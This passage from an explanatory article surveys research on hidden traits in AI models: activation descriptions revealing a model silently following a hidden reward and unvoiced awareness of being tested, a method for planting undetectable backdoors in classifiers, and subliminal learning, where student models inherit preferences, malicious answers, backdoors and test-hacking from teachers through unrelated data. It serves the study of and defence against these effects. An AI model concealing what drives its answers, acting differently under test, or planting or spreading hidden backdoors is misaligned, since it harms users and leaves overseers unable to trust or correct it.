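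More training doesn't solve this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen proposed rewarding a description for fitting a range of possible activations instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of these errors. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly. Descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training, and doing it only for a short period at the end worked better.

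A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

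The researchers couldn't check directly whether the model believed it was in a test, but the descriptions varied as one would expect. Testing came up more often in descriptions of safety and ability tests than of real conversations, and it tended to come up less when test prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions suggested awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

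All these methods need the target model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for several open models, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic reports about the activations of its Claude models. Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much computation, so investigators must choose where to look and may miss the important part.

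### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Some hidden behaviour may be impossible for any such method to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank sorting loan applications, and plants a backdoor in it so that a slight change to any application can reverse the decision.

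Their first method works for any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application. Someone who can submit applications but doesn't have the company's secret key provably has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover someone who can inspect the classifier itself, because they may find the signature check.

The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the network's weights and its training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. One kind computes

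$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j \cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big)$$

and approves the application $x$ if the result is positive. The numbers $g_j$ and $b_j$ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the weights $w_j$. To plant the backdoor, the company picks a secret change $s$ and chooses each $g_j$ so that $g_j \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an application then shifts every angle by roughly an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the decision.

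The numbers $g_j$ look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know $s$. Telling them apart efficiently would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The November 2026 attack doesn't directly threaten this assumption, because it exploits extra structure that these lattices don't need to have. The paper also proves a similar result for another kind of simple network with one layer of random weights, using a different assumption about what is hard to compute.

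If the assumptions hold, no oracle, autoencoder or other efficient test can tell these networks from clean ones noticeably better than chance, however capable AI becomes. But the second proof doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and adjust nearly all their weights in training. The secret-keeping models in this section learned their secrets through ordinary fine-tuning, with no cryptography to hide them.

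Even in the simple network, the backdoor is hidden only until someone uses it. Anyone who sees the same application before and after the change can find $s$ by subtracting one from the other. The customer could also prevent this particular backdoor by supplying the random numbers and checking that the company used them.

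## Traits passed between models through unrelated data

AI companies often train one model, called the student, on text that another model, called the teacher, wrote. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that have no apparent connection with the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

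### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Give the teacher an instruction that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. Have it continue 30,000 short lists of random numbers.
3. Throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
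4. Train the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction.

In the original experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model instructed to favour a particular animal or tree. The students named their teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on lists from a teacher without that instruction, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

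Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher that gave malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still gave malicious answers. When a user wrote that they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested murdering him in his sleep, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Such answers were ten times as common as in the control group, according to the news report *A new study just upended AI safety*.

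Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filters had missed some meaningful references. That is plausible for code, but a list of three-digit numbers is unlikely to contain a reference to owls. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying the trait behind them. VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* reports that other models the team asked to classify the data also failed. A simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

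### Why imitation brings the student closer

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move either at least partly in the direction the teacher's moved or at right angles to it.

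Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in a few lines. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how strongly each weight affects each output that the student copies. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. To reduce the difference, the student changes its weights in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the two agree:

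$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and learning to love owls raises the teacher's $a$ by 1 and its $b$ by 3. If a model's answer to some unrelated question is $a + 2b$, the teacher's answer is 7 higher than the student's. Training the student to close the gap raises both its weights, which moves it towards the teacher. If the answer is $3a - b$, the teacher's answer hasn't changed, so the student learns nothing from it.

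The theorem assumes identical starting weights, small training steps, and a student trained to match the teacher's outputs. It doesn't establish how much of the trait will transfer, or whether the student will keep moving in the same direction over thousands of steps.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student, which started with the same weights, learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits without having trained on any, compared with 10% for guessing.

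The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition, but 78% of them pointed slightly towards it. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem can persist through ordinary training, at least in a tiny network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra outputs and the digit scores depend on the same inner layers, so copying one changes the other.

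The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiments, because the teacher there had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that the student learns to make a similar shift without the instruction. For some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, adding such a shift directly to a model didn't produce the preference, and neither did training on the teacher's data.

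### How alike the models have to be

Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred mainly between copies of the same model. Cloud told VentureBeat that developers could avoid this transfer by choosing a teacher and student from different model families.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student model need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia and OLMo, small open models that come in many variants. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical increase in those cases.

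| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting network therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Cloud's advice still looks like a sound way to reduce the risk, but it can't eliminate the risk, since one student with different starting weights gained 61 points. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

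Transfer between different models was more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. Some developers use this method because the probabilities convey more than the words alone. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from a version of this training, transfer fell sharply.

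Preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to show the preference. Later work found that people and models could often still identify the preference by reading the remaining answers. Imperfect filtering may therefore explain these cases better than the effect seen with number lists.

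### An effect that depends on the setup

OpenAI no longer offers the service that Cloud and colleagues used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders have to test other models. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, where a student model gave Donald Trump's name in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that loved dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, but mostly less strongly than numbers did.

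*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by restricting how a model's weights can change. Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time with the most restrictive form of LoRA and 3% with unrestricted training. But unrestricted training also transferred the preference when they used far more lists, and other ways of restricting the weight changes also strengthened the transfer. LoRA therefore isn't the cause, but it makes the effect much easier to produce.

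This is awkward for developers, who might expect restrained training to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that restraint favours simple changes, and that a general liking for cats fits the lists more simply than thousands of separate adjustments would.

Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences and small models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that better letter counting, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in agent tests can also transfer, but that transfer depends on the precise setup.

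### No message to decode

Subliminal learning can happen without anyone intending to pass on a trait, whereas an acrostic has a writer who chose the hidden word and a rule for reading it. There may be no rule that turns the numbers into the word "owl". The trait appears only when a suitable network trains on the lists, and the same lists may have little effect on a different network. A model that gets better at reading therefore won't necessarily find anything in them.

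The lists do contain statistical evidence, though. In Cachin's terms, the owl instruction slightly changes how probable each list is. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, measured the change with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. He calculated how probable each list $x$ would be after a description of an assistant that loves owls, and after one of an assistant that loves trains:

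$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{owls}) - \log P(x \mid \text{trains})$$

A single list gives little evidence, but when the scores for 30 lists were added up, the owl-loving teacher's total was higher than the train-loving teacher's in 96% of comparisons. When asked to choose between the two instructions, the model that wrote the lists was right 61% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time. So when models are asked about a trait and fail to spot it, that is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the data contains no trace of it.

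When the choice was between owls and eagles, Amram's method was only slightly better than asking. On number lists, it couldn't tell a secret goal of harming the user from one of befriending them, although it did much better on written answers. Someone also has to name the possible traits in advance, so the method would miss a trait that nobody has thought of, which is a developer's main worry.

Altering the data isn't a reliable remedy either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Shuffling wouldn't change those frequencies, so it may not remove the whole effect.

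### Comparing models instead of reading data

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for an unknown trait in the students' weights. They have one teacher write datasets for several tasks, train a separate copy of the same model on each dataset, and compare how the weights changed. The copies learn different skills depending on the task, but they should all pick up the teacher's trait about equally.

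Suppose four datasets strengthen arithmetic by 9, 1, 6 and 0 units, and a love of owls by 1, 1.1, 0.9 and 1. Arithmetic has the larger average, 4 against 1, but it varies far more. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.3 for arithmetic and 200 for owls, so the owls stand out. The full method does this for all directions at once:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights, $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated direction of the trait.

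To identify the trait, the researchers exaggerate the change in that direction and watch what the model does. In their tests, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to questions about other subjects. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference with little loss of skill. The method has an advantage over Amram's because nobody has to guess the trait first. But Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one small model. The method also always returns a direction, whether or not the teacher has a trait, and it could miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

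Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, describes a simpler check that needs only the student and the model it started from, and looks for words that have become unusually probable. In one test, students learned from a teacher's probabilities with a company's name removed, but the probability they gave that name still rose to 40% on average. The check can catch a preference like this, but not behaviour with no telltale word, such as agreeing with whatever the user claims. That tendency also passed from teacher to student, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

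### Keeping records of where data came from

A developer can't tell which model wrote a list of numbers by inspecting it. A record of the teacher model, the network it started from and its instructions would show which student models are most at risk of picking up its traits. Cloud and colleagues concluded that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behavior, but the origins of models and training data", according to Live Science.

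Companies need such records most when they train a new model on the output of an earlier one that started from the same network. If they discover that the earlier model had a harmful trait, they can also use the records to find which datasets it wrote and which models trained on them. The records should also cover models that grade or select data, because *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased model could influence a student just by choosing the better of two answers.

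Records of a dataset's origin help less when someone lies about it. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the original paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a malicious goal, have it write useful training data, and publish the data for others to use. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A developer who doubts a dataset's origin could choose a student model from a different family than the teacher, but would first have to know the teacher's family.
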